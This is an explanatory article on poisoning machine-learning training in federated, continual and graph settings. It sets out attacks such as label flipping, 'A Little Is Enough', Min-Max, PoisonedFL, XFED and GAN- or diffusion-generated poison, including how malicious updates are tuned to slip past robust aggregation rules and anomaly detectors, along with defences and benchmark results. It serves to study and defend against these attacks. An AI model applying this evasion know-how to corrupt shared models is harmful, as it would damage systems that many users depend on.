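# Data poisoning and manipulation of training in distributed, continual and graph-based machine learning

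## Poisoning, and training that is shared, ongoing or done on graphs

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model through its training data or through updates to its parameters. A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets those numbers by fitting the function to examples. Anyone who can alter the examples or submit false parameter updates has some influence over how the model behaves for everyone who uses it. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and an attack on spam filters followed in 2008, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

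Much of the research on poisoning assumes that one organisation gathers a dataset and trains a model on it once. Many systems are trained in ways that give attackers more access. Phones jointly train a keyboard model without pooling what their owners type, filters keep learning after release, and some models learn from graphs, where one record affects the predictions for its neighbours.

### Attacks on training and attacks on inputs

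A spam filter, for example, trains on emails labelled spam or legitimate and then sorts new mail. A spammer who misspells a tell-tale word to get a message through is carrying out an evasion attack, which changes the message but not the filter. If the spammer instead gets misleading emails into the training set, that is a poisoning attack, and the damaged filter then sorts all later mail.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples or their labels. Model poisoning corrupts a shared model directly, through false parameter updates. It only works if outsiders can supply parameters, so NIST finds it mostly in federated learning (explained below) and in supply chains, where a company builds on someone else's models or components.

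Attackers also differ in the errors they want. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on inputs in general. In the 2008 case, Nelson and colleagues wrote spam padded with many words common in legitimate mail. A filter trained on those messages learned to associate these words with spam and blocked legitimate mail, which quickly makes a filter useless. A targeted attack causes errors only on chosen inputs, classes or tasks. For example, the filter might block one firm's invoices but handle all other mail correctly. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a phrase that lets any message through. Researchers measure targeted attacks and backdoors by the attack success rate, the share of targeted or triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. They usually report it with accuracy on clean inputs,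 because a visible drop in accuracy is likely to lead someone to inspect the filter.

Some backdoors work without the attacker controlling the test input. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, built "semantic" backdoors, whose trigger is a natural feature of the scene. An image classifier can be made to label every car with a racing stripe as a bird, for example, without the attacker altering the photograph. A spam filter with such a backdoor could misfile mail from people who happened to use an ordinary phrase. NIST therefore goes too far in describing backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both training data and test inputs, on the grounds that somebody has to put the trigger into the input.

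Attackers also differ in how much control they have over labels. In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels, while in a clean-label attack the labels stay correct and the attacker changes only the content, usually slightly. NIST considers clean-label attacks realistic for malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a public threat-analysis service but antivirus signatures determine its label.

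### Poisoning as a two-level problem

A data poisoner never sets the model's parameters. The victim does that, by training as usual on whatever data has arrived, and the attacker's success depends on the model that comes out. This gives an optimisation problem with a second one inside it, which the literature calls bilevel. For an untargeted attack, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than a hundred papers, write it essentially as follows:

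$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; L(\mathcal V,\theta^\star)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \theta^\star\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal L(\mathcal D\cup\mathcal D_p^{\delta},\,\theta)$$

The right-hand part is the victim's training run. $\mathcal D$ is the set of clean examples, $\mathcal D_p$ is the set the attacker controls, and $\mathcal D_p^{\delta}$ is that set after the attacker makes changes $\delta$. The training loss $\mathcal L$ measures how badly parameters $\theta$ fit $\mathcal D$ and $\mathcal D_p^{\delta}$ together, and $\theta^\star$ is the choice of parameters that fits them best. The left-hand part is the attacker's problem. $\mathcal V$ is a set of clean validation examples on which the attacker estimates the damage, and $L$ is the model's loss on them. $\Delta$ is the attacker's budget, the set of changes the attacker may make.

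A toy spam filter illustrates the two levels. Suppose it scores each email from 0 to 1 by its share of advertising words, and blocks anything above the midpoint between the average spam score and the average legitimate score. With 90 spam emails averaging 0.8 and 90 legitimate ones averaging 0.2, the threshold is 0.5. An attacker who wants legitimate mail blocked can add ten emails that the operator will label as spam. The best choice is emails with no advertising words, which lower the spam average to 0.72 and the threshold to 0.46. The filter then also blocks legitimate mail scoring between 0.46 and 0.5. The inner problem in this example only requires computing two averages, so the attacker can work out the consequences of each choice by hand.

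An attack result means little without the attacker's budget, which can cap the size of the change to each example or the share of the training set that the attacker controls. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) instead lets the attacker shift the recorded outcome of any point in a regression dataset, but caps the total shift.

In a targeted attack, the attacker minimises $L(\mathcal V,\theta^\star)+L(\mathcal V_t,\theta^\star)$, where $\mathcal V_t$ pairs the target inputs with the wrong answers the attacker wants. The first term keeps the model accurate on other inputs. In a backdoor attack, the inputs in $\mathcal V_t$ contain the trigger. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) covers untargeted and targeted attacks with one formulation, in which the attacker maximises an arbitrary objective over a chosen set of target points.

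Solving the problem for a real model takes a lot of computation, because each candidate change requires a new training run. Early attackers of classical models used calculus to avoid this. By the chain rule, a poisoned example's effect on the validation loss is its effect on the trained parameters multiplied by their effect on the loss. Computing the effect on the parameters involves inverting a matrix of second derivatives with one row per parameter, which is infeasible for a large neural network. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided the inversion by replacing the full training run with several steps of gradient descent (the standard procedure of repeatedly and slightly adjusting parameters to lower the loss) and differentiating back through those steps.

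Other methods don't attempt the bilevel problem, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats them as heuristics for it. The simplest is label flipping. Random flips can do far less damage than well-chosen ones, but finding the best flips is NP-hard, as Cinà and colleagues note. In 2022, they also judged it unclear whether untargeted data poisoning could seriously harm deep networks in practice, because the attacks that worked had to alter a large fraction of the training set.

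### Goal, knowledge and capability

Researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal specifies which of the kinds of error above the attacker wants to cause, and whether any wrong answer is enough or the attacker needs a particular one.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but they give defenders a worst case to test against. Sources define black-box differently, so two "black-box" results can rest on quite different assumptions. Cinà and colleagues include an attacker with partial knowledge who collects similar data, trains a surrogate model to stand in for the target, and crafts poison against the surrogate, relying on it to transfer to the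 target. NIST calls the same attacker gray-box. Knowledge of the test inputs also matters, because poison tailored to one email may have no effect on a similar one. Papers often leave this assumption implicit.

Capability is what the attacker can change and how much. In classic data poisoning, the attacker controls a fraction of the training examples but no part of the training procedure, whereas a company hired to train the model controls the whole procedure. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point to a combination peculiar to federated learning, in which the attacker fully controls how a few compromised clients train and what they submit, but has no control over the other clients.

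### Federated learning

In federated learning, clients such as phones, hospitals or banks keep their data and send model updates to a server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). The intended uses included phone keyboards. In the running example, a mail app would train a shared spam filter on people's inboxes without uploading their mail.

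Training goes in rounds. At round $t$ the server picks $m$ of the $n$ clients at random and sends them the current joint model, whose parameters are $G^t$. Client $i$ trains this model further on its own data, arrives at local parameters $L_i^{t+1}$, and sends back the difference $L_i^{t+1}-G^t$. The server then computes the next joint model with an aggregation rule, here in the form that Bagdasaryan and colleagues use:

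$$G^{t+1}=G^t+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\right)$$

The number $\eta$ controls how far the joint model moves in one round. If $\eta=n/m$, the new joint model is the average of the $m$ local models. McMahan and colleagues weight each client by its number of training examples.

This rule does not limit the size of a single difference, so a client that submits one ten times as large as an honest client's has the influence of ten clients. Robust aggregation rules replace the plain average to limit that influence.

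Clients' data can differ greatly. One user's inbox may be full of invoices and another's full of party invitations, perhaps in a different language. Researchers call such heterogeneous data non-IID, and McMahan and colleagues allow for the extreme case in which the loss on one client's data is an arbitrarily bad approximation to the overall loss. Updates from honest clients then differ widely, so an unusual update is weak evidence of an attack. The same paper lists clients that "send corrupted updates" among the practical issues a deployed system must address, but leaves them outside its scope.

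Updates can also leak private information. For example, the server might be able to tell from a phone's update which words its owner has typed. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. In the basic scheme from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the sum. The paper analyses the threat from a curious or lying server and assumes that every client follows the protocol honestly. In a poisoning attack, the server is honest and some clients are malicious, and secure aggregation hides the malicious updates from the server along with the honest ones.

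### Continual learning

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or data batches without retraining it from scratch. A spam filter needs something like this because spam changes every month and retraining on the whole archive costs money.

The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on new data. As Kluss and Bunzel (2026) explain in *Catastrophic Learning*, it occurs when the parameter changes that reduce the loss on a new task conflict with those that helped on old tasks. For example, a filter updated on a month of cryptocurrency scams might stop recognising pharmacy spam. Designers trade stability (keeping old knowledge) against plasticity (acquiring new knowledge), since a perfectly stable filter would learn nothing about the new scams.

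One remedy penalises parameter change. A typical version trains on the new batch with the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_j \omega_j\left(\theta_j-\theta_j^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

where $\theta_j^{\text{old}}$ is the value of parameter $j$ before the update, $\omega_j$ is an estimate of how much the old tasks depend on it, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A large $\lambda$ buys stability at the price of plasticity.

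The most common remedy is replay, which mixes old examples, or synthetic imitations of them, into each new batch. iCaRL, for instance, keeps a fixed-size buffer of representative images from earlier classes. The remaining approach gives each task its own parameters. DER, for example, freezes the parts of the network that extract features for old tasks and adds a new part for each new task.

All these remedies carry something forward from past training, whether parameter values, stored examples or frozen components. If a poisoned batch has shaped what a remedy carries forward, the remedy may help preserve the damage. An attacker can also target plasticity, making the model worse at learning from future data.

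### Graphs and neighbour averaging

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. In Cora, a standard test dataset, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are citations. Each paper has 1,433 features recording the words it contains, and the task is to assign it to one of seven topics. A spam filter can also work on a graph, where the nodes are accounts and an edge joins two accounts if one has written to the other.

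A graph neural network computes each node's representation, a list of numbers summarising the node, from the node's own features and its neighbours'. One simple version averages them:

$$h_v'=\sigma\!\left(W\,\frac{1}{|N(v)|+1}\sum_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}h_u\right)$$

$h_v$ is the current representation of node $v$, which starts as the node's features, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The sum runs over the neighbours and $v$ itself, and the fraction turns it into an average. $W$ is a matrix of parameters learned in training, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $h_v'$ is the new representation. Repeating the step with a separate $W$ brings in information from the neighbours' neighbours.

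When a model averages an account's features equally with those of its three contacts, each of the four accounts supplies a quarter of the result. If a spammer creates a fourth contact, the account's own share falls to a fifth, and the spammer's features make up another fifth. The spammer has changed how the model represents somebody else's account without altering that account's features.

A label's influence spreads in a similar way. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a finding by Lingam and colleagues that flipping even one label can significantly disrupt a graph model's accuracy, and attributes this to the dependence between data points. Poisoning and evasion are also harder to separate in graph tasks. In the usual set-up for a dataset such as Cora, the model trains on some nodes and predicts the labels of others in the same graph, so a false edge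 added before training affects both training and prediction.

### Who can write to training, when, and what the defender can see

| Setting | Who can write to training | When | What the defender can inspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One dataset, trained on once | Whoever supplies or labels the data | Before training | All the data and the model |
| Federated learning | Any selected client, through its data or its update | Any round | The joint model, and single updates only without secure aggregation; never the clients' data |
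| Continual learning | Whoever supplies any batch | At every update | The newest batch, the model, and whatever old data the system has kept |
| Graphs | Whoever can create nodes, edges, features or labels | Before training, and often up to the moment of prediction | The whole graph, if one party holds it |

Attackers must act before a model exists if it trains only once, but they can study the released system first if training continues. NIST describes large-scale attempts to poison Gmail's spam classifier by sending it millions of emails. It also describes an incident in which someone uploaded many near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which led to misclassification of that family. In both cases, the attackers prepared their samples after the initial release and relied on later updates to include them.

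In federated learning, a malicious server can alter the joint model directly and outsiders can intercept messages between the parties, so clients are not the only possible attackers (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*). Most work on poisoning nonetheless assumes an honest server that is trying to defend itself but has limited information about the attack. Under secure aggregation, such a server can detect a fault by testing the joint model, but it cannot trace the fault to a client.

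Real systems also combine these settings. Federated models keep taking updates throughout deployment, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress, so a malicious client that misses one round can wait for another. Graphs can also be split between clients. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that divide Cora and similar datasets into subgraphs, one per client, and reports that removing the edges between clients to protect privacy significantly degrades the model's performance. With this split, nobody holds the whole graph, so a defender checking a suspicious link may have only one end of it.

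## False data and false updates in federated learning

Suppose five clients propose changes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 to the same parameter. The average and the median are both 1.0. If the last client submits −100 instead of 1.2, the average drops to −19.24, while the median only drops to 0.9. The other four proposals add up to 3.8, so this client can make the average any value $M$ by submitting $5M-3.8$. The median stays between 0.9 and 1.0 whatever the client submits.

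Robust aggregation rules are meant to give the server this kind of protection for a whole model. Researchers call a client that may submit anything "Byzantine". Most of the attacks below are untargeted.

### Rules that limit a client's influence

An update contains one number for every parameter, often millions. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter separately. For each parameter, the trimmed mean drops the $m$ largest and $m$ smallest values, where $m$ is the number of malicious clients the server is meant to withstand, and averages the rest.

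Krum compares whole updates. For each update $g_i$ out of $n$, the server adds up the squared distances to the $n-m-2$ nearest other updates, a set written $N_i$ here. It then adopts the update with the smallest total:

$$\text{Krum}=g_{i^\star},\qquad i^\star=\arg\min_i\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert^2$$

The server discards all the other clients' work from that round. A variant, Multi-Krum, keeps several low-scoring updates and averages them.

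Norm bounding limits the length of updates: the server shrinks any update longer than a limit $\tau$ to length $\tau$ and then averages. Centred clipping instead limits each update's distance from a centre $v$, usually the previous round's aggregate:

$$v_{\text{new}}=v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert g_i-v\rVert}\right)$$

FLTrust requires a small clean dataset on the server, called the root dataset. The server trains on it to get a reference update, then gives each client a trust score based on the angle between the client's update and the reference (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*). The server gives no weight to updates that point away from the reference and rescales the others to the reference's length.

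| Rule | Result when the fifth client submits −100 | What the rule assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | −19.24 | Every client is honest |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.9 | Honest clients are a majority and roughly agree on each parameter |
| Trimmed mean ($m=1$) | 0.9 | At most $m$ clients are malicious, and their values are extreme |
| Krum ($m=1$) | 0.9 or 1.0 (a tie) | Honest updates lie closest together, and one of them can stand for all |
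| Norm bounding (limit 2) | 0.36 | A harmful update has to be long |
| Centred clipping (centre 1, limit 0.5) | 0.86 | The previous aggregate is close to the right answer |
| FLTrust (reference 1.0) | 1.0 | The root dataset resembles the clients' data |

### Shifts small enough to pass as disagreement

All the robust aggregation rules withstand a false update of −100. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) examines how much damage attackers can do while keeping their updates close to those of other participants.

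Honest clients submit different updates because they train on different examples. Suppose their values for a given parameter have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The attackers all submit $\mu-z\sigma$ (or $\mu+z\sigma$) for that parameter, and they use the same small $z$ for every parameter. If everyone's data comes from the same distribution, the attackers don't need to see the honest updates, because they can estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from what their own clients would have submitted honestly.

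The bound on $z$ comes from counting clients. Out of 50 clients, 26 are a majority. If 12 are malicious, they need 14 honest clients whose values happen to lie even further out than theirs, which leaves 24 of the 38 honest clients on the other side. The attackers' value is then the median. If honest values follow a normal distribution, this works as long as no more than a share 24/38 ≈ 0.63 of the distribution lies on the inner side, which gives $z\approx0.34$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of attacks and defences, give the general formula for $n$ clients of which $f$ are malicious, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

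$$z^{\max}=\max\left\{z:\ \Phi(z)<\frac{n-\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor}{n-f}\right\}$$

With 24 malicious clients out of 50, the attackers need only two of the 26 honest clients to lie further out than they do, so the share of honest clients closer in is 24/26 ≈ 0.92 and $z\approx1.43$. The 2019 preprint divides by all 50 clients instead of the 26 honest ones and gets 1.75. This overstates how far out the attackers can go, since on average only about one of the 26 honest values lies that far out, and the attack needs two.

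With 12 malicious clients, the median ends up 0.34σ from where it should be. The plain average moves by only 12/50 of that, about 0.08σ, so the median does worse here than no defence.

Such shifts matter because they push every parameter at once, round after round. Baruch and colleagues first measured the effect without any defence, by shifting every worker's parameters. A shift of 0.5σ cut accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, but only from 96.1% to 89.0% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They attribute the difference to CIFAR-10 being the harder task, on which workers disagree more and σ is therefore larger.

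Krum fails for a different reason. Any honest update has some parameters far from the mean because there are so many parameters. The malicious update deviates slightly in every parameter but not far in any, so its total distance to the other updates can be the smallest, and Krum then adopts it outright. With a fifth of the workers corrupt and a shift of 1σ, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 66% of its original level under Krum, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then takes a trimmed mean, lost 52%. A shift of 1σ is more than three times what the formula above allows for that many attackers, so the attackers did this damage without controlling the median.

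Baruch and colleagues studied workers whose data all comes from one distribution, as in a data centre. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, asked whether its message was a tautology, since defences can be expected to fail when their assumptions don't hold. The meta-review also noted that some of the attacked methods may still be robust in their original setting. The criticism is fair, but the assumption here is that honest updates vary little, and a federated learning server cannot make that true. Heterogeneous data increases σ, the spread of honest updates, so attackers can alter their updates more while staying within the normal range.

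### Attacks on direction, and on a known rule

Inner-product manipulation exploits a gap in what the early proofs guarantee. Training makes progress only if the joint update has a positive inner product with the true update, meaning that the two point in broadly the same direction. *Fall of Empires* (2019) points out that the guarantees for the coordinate-wise median and Krum limit the distance between the two updates but don't ensure that their inner product is positive.

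For example, suppose five honest clients submit −2, 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the honest average is 1, and four attackers submit −0.1. The median of the nine values is −0.1. This is 1.1 away from the honest average, well within the honest clients' standard deviation of 2, but it moves the parameter the wrong way. A plain average would have given about 0.51, which is too small but has the right sign. The attack should get easier late in training, when the true gradient is small but the clients' updates still differ substantially.

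*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes the "A Little Is Enough" and inner-product manipulation attacks in the same form. The attackers submit $\bar g+\zeta a$, where $\bar g$ is an estimate of the true gradient, $a$ is a direction and $\zeta$ sets the strength. In "A Little Is Enough", $a$ is the negative of the vector of standard deviations. In inner-product manipulation, $a=-\bar g$, so the attackers submit $(1-\zeta)\bar g$, which points opposite to $\bar g$ when $\zeta$ exceeds 1.

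The Fang attack instead assumes that the attacker knows the aggregation rule, so an attacker who doesn't has to assume one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe how it works against Krum. The attackers average the models that their own clients would honestly have produced, and note whether each parameter is about to go up or down. They then construct a model in which every parameter moves the opposite way by the same amount $\lambda$. They run Krum on this model and their own honest ones to look for a $\lambda$ at which Krum would select the crafted model. If the search fails, they add more crafted models so that the first one has close neighbours.

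Min-Max and Min-Sum don't depend on a particular rule. The attackers again submit the honest average plus $\gamma$ times a harmful direction, and look for the largest $\gamma$ that keeps the result $g_{\text{mal}}$ within the spread of the honest updates. In Min-Max, the malicious update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i\lVert g_{\text{mal}}-g_i\rVert\le\max_{i,j}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert$$

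Min-Sum uses total distance. The sum of squared distances from $g_{\text{mal}}$ to all honest updates may not exceed the largest such sum for any honest update. Xiao and colleagues call this the stricter constraint, and say that Min-Sum is often the more effective attack on distance-based rules because its updates look more like honest ones. In both attacks, the malicious updates can be about as far from the average as an honest update is. Honest deviations point in many different directions and largely cancel, whereas the malicious ones all point the same way. (The Mimic attack avoids deviating at all: the attackers copy one honest client's update, which gives that client too much influence.)

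### Pushing the same way for many rounds

The attackers described so far compute a new malicious update each round from that round's honest updates, so their updates in different rounds can point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. Taking 400 equal steps in the same direction moves a model 400 step lengths from its starting point, while taking them in random directions typically moves it only about 20, because in that case the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps.

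PoisonedFL is based on this difference. At the start, the attacker picks a random sign, plus or minus, for each parameter, and all the malicious clients push the parameters in those directions throughout training. Only the size of the push changes, depending on whether the joint model seems to be moving as intended. The attacker needs no honest data and no knowledge of the aggregation rule, and the malicious clients can be fake ones that the attacker registers.

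*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) reports tests of PoisonedFL on CIFAR-10 in which 20% of clients were fake. The attack lowered accuracy by 51 percentage points under the trimmed mean and 38 under the median, but only 3.5 under Multi-Krum. This fits the mechanism, since the median and the trimmed mean can let a small bias through in every round, and biases in the same direction add up, whereas Multi-Krum can exclude the fake updates altogether.

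The proposed defence is for the server or the clients to combine information from many rounds. A shift of 0.34σ is hard to detect in a single round. But if an honest client's errors are independent from round to round, the average of its last 100 updates has a standard deviation of σ/10, and the same shift is 3.4 times that. This is why centred clipping is combined with momentum, where each client submits a running average of its gradients. Honest running averages lie closer together than single updates, so the server can use a tighter clipping limit.

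*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes another defence based on past updates, which predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags large discrepancies. This defence should struggle to detect PoisonedFL, because a client whose updates always push the model in the same direction is easy to predict.

Memory also has limits that depend on the deployment. In one of the simulations by Mouri and colleagues, the server picks 500 of 50,000 clients per round, so each client takes part about once in 100 rounds and builds little history. When data is heterogeneous, honest clients also differ from the average in consistent ways, and averaging over many rounds makes those differences stand out just as it makes an attack stand out. The history may also be poisoned. Xiao and colleagues use a running average of past aggregates as a reference direction to keep honest clients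 from drifting apart, but in the version meant to withstand attacks, they replace it with a reference computed from a root dataset.

### Attackers who do not coordinate

Most of the attacks above require the attackers to communicate, since they pool their honest updates to estimate the mean and spread and then submit matching vectors. Mouri and colleagues consider this unrealistic on a large scale, because firewalls could detect the traffic and devices keep joining and leaving. In their attack, XFED, the malware on each device runs independently.

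Each malicious client computes its honest update $\phi$ and subtracts a multiple of its own direction:

$$\phi_{\text{mal}}=\phi-\mu\,\frac{\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert}$$

If $\mu$ is larger than the length of $\phi$, the result points in the opposite direction to $\phi$. The client sets $\mu$ from the history of the joint model. For each parameter, it takes the median change between rounds and adds a multiple of the typical deviation from that median, and $\mu$ is the length of the resulting vector. The idea is that after enough rounds, honest updates differ from each other by about as much as the joint model changes between rounds. Because the server sends the joint model to every participant, the attackers arrive at similar values of $\mu$ without communicating, and if their data is similar, at similar directions as well.

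The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack cost on MNIST, with 20% malicious clients.

| Aggregation | Accuracy without attack | A Little Is Enough | Fang | Min-Max | Min-Sum | PoisonedFL | XFED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 95.0 | 5.0 | 85.2 | 17.7 | 9.4 | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| Median | 94.6 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 13.6 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
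| Multi-Krum | 94.6 | 7.7 | 11.9 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 4.7 | 12.5 |
| SignGuard | 95.3 | 5.3 | – | 25.2 | 12.7 | 6.9 | 81.2 |
| FLAME | 93.3 | 11.3 | – | 34.1 | 14.9 | 3.6 | 79.2 |
| FLTrust | 95.5 | 7.4 | – | 8.3 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

SignGuard and FLAME, newer defences that group updates into clusters and drop the suspicious ones, fail almost completely against XFED. Mouri and colleagues conclude that existing defences are not robust, but the older rules do better in their tests. Under the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, XFED lowers accuracy on MNIST by 12 to 15 points. The other attacks do about as much damage, and the Fang attack, in which the attacker knows the rule, does more under two of the three. Unless stated otherwise, the tests use identically distributed data for all but one dataset. This favours XFED, which relies on clients having similar updates.

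FLTrust is the strongest defense overall. Mouri and colleagues object that its root dataset breaks the principle that the server stores no client data. This objection applies only if the data comes from clients. An operator may be able to collect a small dataset elsewhere, but it has to resemble client data that the operator cannot see.

### Poisoning through the training data

A malicious client can also follow the protocol exactly and corrupt only its training data. Its update is then the genuine result of training and has a fairly ordinary size. The classic method is label flipping, where a client with $L$ classes numbered from 0 might replace each label $l$ with $L-l-1$, a random label or one fixed label.

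The standard objection is that averaging dilutes such attacks. If a fifth of the clients train on wrong labels, the other four fifths still pull the model towards the right ones and start correcting the damage in the next round. Mouri and colleagues cite several earlier studies for the view that data poisoning barely lowers a joint model's accuracy.

Experiments by Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PCDM*, largely support this. They simulated 100 clients, of which 20 took part in each round. When 30% of the clients flipped labels, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 98.1% on MNIST and from 76.3% to 72.9% on CIFAR-10. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, from 55.7% to 46.7%. This dataset has a hundred classes and only 500 training images for each, so there are fewer correctly labelled images per class to outweigh the wrong labels.

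Flipped labels also produce updates that differ noticeably from those of honest clients. Sun and colleagues try to avoid this by generating the poisoned examples with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. In their attack, PCDM, each malicious client trains such a generator on its own data but mixes a "poisoning vector" of random numbers into the image features at every step. It also uses a few large noise steps instead of many small ones, so the generator never learns to remove noise properly. The generated images still resemble the originals and keep their labels, but they are vague and carry misleading features. The client then trains on them as normal. Using fewer steps also makes the attack faster. Generating 3,000 images in the style of CIFAR-10 took 211 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, compared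 with 1,445 seconds for a standard diffusion model.

An earlier attack, VagueGAN, uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. GANs tend to produce images with little variety. Sun and colleagues found that updates from clients using VagueGAN were suspiciously similar, while updates from clients using PCDM were spread out like those of honest clients. A defence that reviews the distribution of each client's parameters over time did relatively well against VagueGAN but failed to detect PCDM.

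PCDM does somewhat more damage than label flipping, but not much on the easier datasets. With 30% malicious clients and identically distributed data, accuracy under PCDM ended at 97.1% on MNIST, 71.7% on CIFAR-10 and 37.3% on CIFAR-100. VagueGAN did more damage in some of the CIFAR-100 tests. With 30% malicious clients and heterogeneous data, for example, accuracy was 35.1% under VagueGAN and 37.2% under PCDM. An attack that lowers accuracy by a few points is easier to hide than one that wrecks the model, and Sun and colleagues describe a trade-off between damage and stealth.

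Their tests of robust aggregation, run with a larger network, raise a further question, namely whether the defence is worth its price. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-100 under PCDM:

| Aggregation | No malicious clients | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 66.0 | 63.6 | 60.7 | 55.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 52.7 | 52.4 | 51.7 | 50.7 |
| SignGuard | 63.6 | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
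| LASA | 64.0 | 63.2 | 62.8 | 61.2 |

Sun and colleagues call PCDM a substantial threat to all of these defences. Multi-Krum, however, loses only two points to the attack. But it loses 13 points even without an attack, so an operator using it is worse off than one who simply averages updates while 30% of clients poison the model. LASA, which filters updates layer by layer, loses two points without an attack and less than three more when attacked.

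The dilution objection is weaker for targeted attacks, where the attacker only needs to change one kind of prediction. Liu and colleagues designed PoiCGAN to make a model label images of one class, the source, as another, the target. It uses a conditional GAN, whose generator takes a label as input. The malicious client trains the discriminator to classify real source-class images paired with the target label as genuine. The generator learns to produce images that pass this test, so when given the target label it produces images that look like the source class, which gives the client poisoned data with the labels already flipped.

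Liu and colleagues tested PoiCGAN on images of steel defects, power-line faults and surface textures, with 20 clients, 40% of them malicious. The attack succeeded 83.97% of the time on average, 15.57 to 30.8 points more than three earlier attacks (the abstract wrongly gives 83.97% as the improvement). Accuracy on the main task fell by an average of 8.87 points, compared with more than 20 for the earlier attacks. Under three defences (Krum, FLAME and one that adapts the learning rate), PoiCGAN's success rate averaged 67.17%, compared with 16% to 30% for the earlier attacks.

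These results are strong, though 40% is a large share of attackers and the power-line dataset has only 146 test images. A side experiment suggests why generated examples might work better than flipped labels alone. As the generator trained for longer, the success rate rose and then fell. Liu and colleagues argue that it fell because near-perfect copies of source images amount to ordinary label flipping, which directly conflicts with what the model learns from honest clients.

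### A defence that starts from trusted clients

Most of the robust rules above fail if malicious clients are in the majority, and many need an estimate of how many there are. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who also switch between honest and malicious behaviour from round to round, so their number keeps changing. Its defence assumes instead that the server knows at least two clients to be honest.

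The server projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most, which turns each update into a point on a plane. It then groups points that have enough neighbours within a certain radius, which it sets from the distances between the trusted clients' points. It treats the group containing the trusted clients as honest, but keeps only the members that lie close enough to a trusted client. This prevents attackers from forming a chain of points that leads out of the honest group.

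Honest clients with unusual data may fall outside the group. To recover them, a small neural network generates artificial points around the group's edge, and the server repeats the grouping with these points included so that they can link the outlying clients to the group. It then discards the artificial points and averages the full updates of the remaining clients. In tests on news recommendation, removing this network lowered performance by only about 0.1 points, compared with 0.7 for removing the projection.

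On CIFAR-10, EnCAgg reached 81.6% accuracy without attackers, close to the 82.0% of plain averaging. The table shows its accuracy under attack and that of some alternatives.

| Aggregation | A Little Is Enough, 10% malicious | Min-Max, 10% | A Little Is Enough, 60% | Min-Max, 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 37.1 | 43.3 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| Median | 31.9 | 32.6 | 16.5 | 17.2 |
| Krum | 73.3 | 71.4 | 17.2 | 17.1 |
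| FLTrust | 56.5 | 53.4 | 20.2 | 19.0 |
| EnCAgg | 81.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 80.4 |

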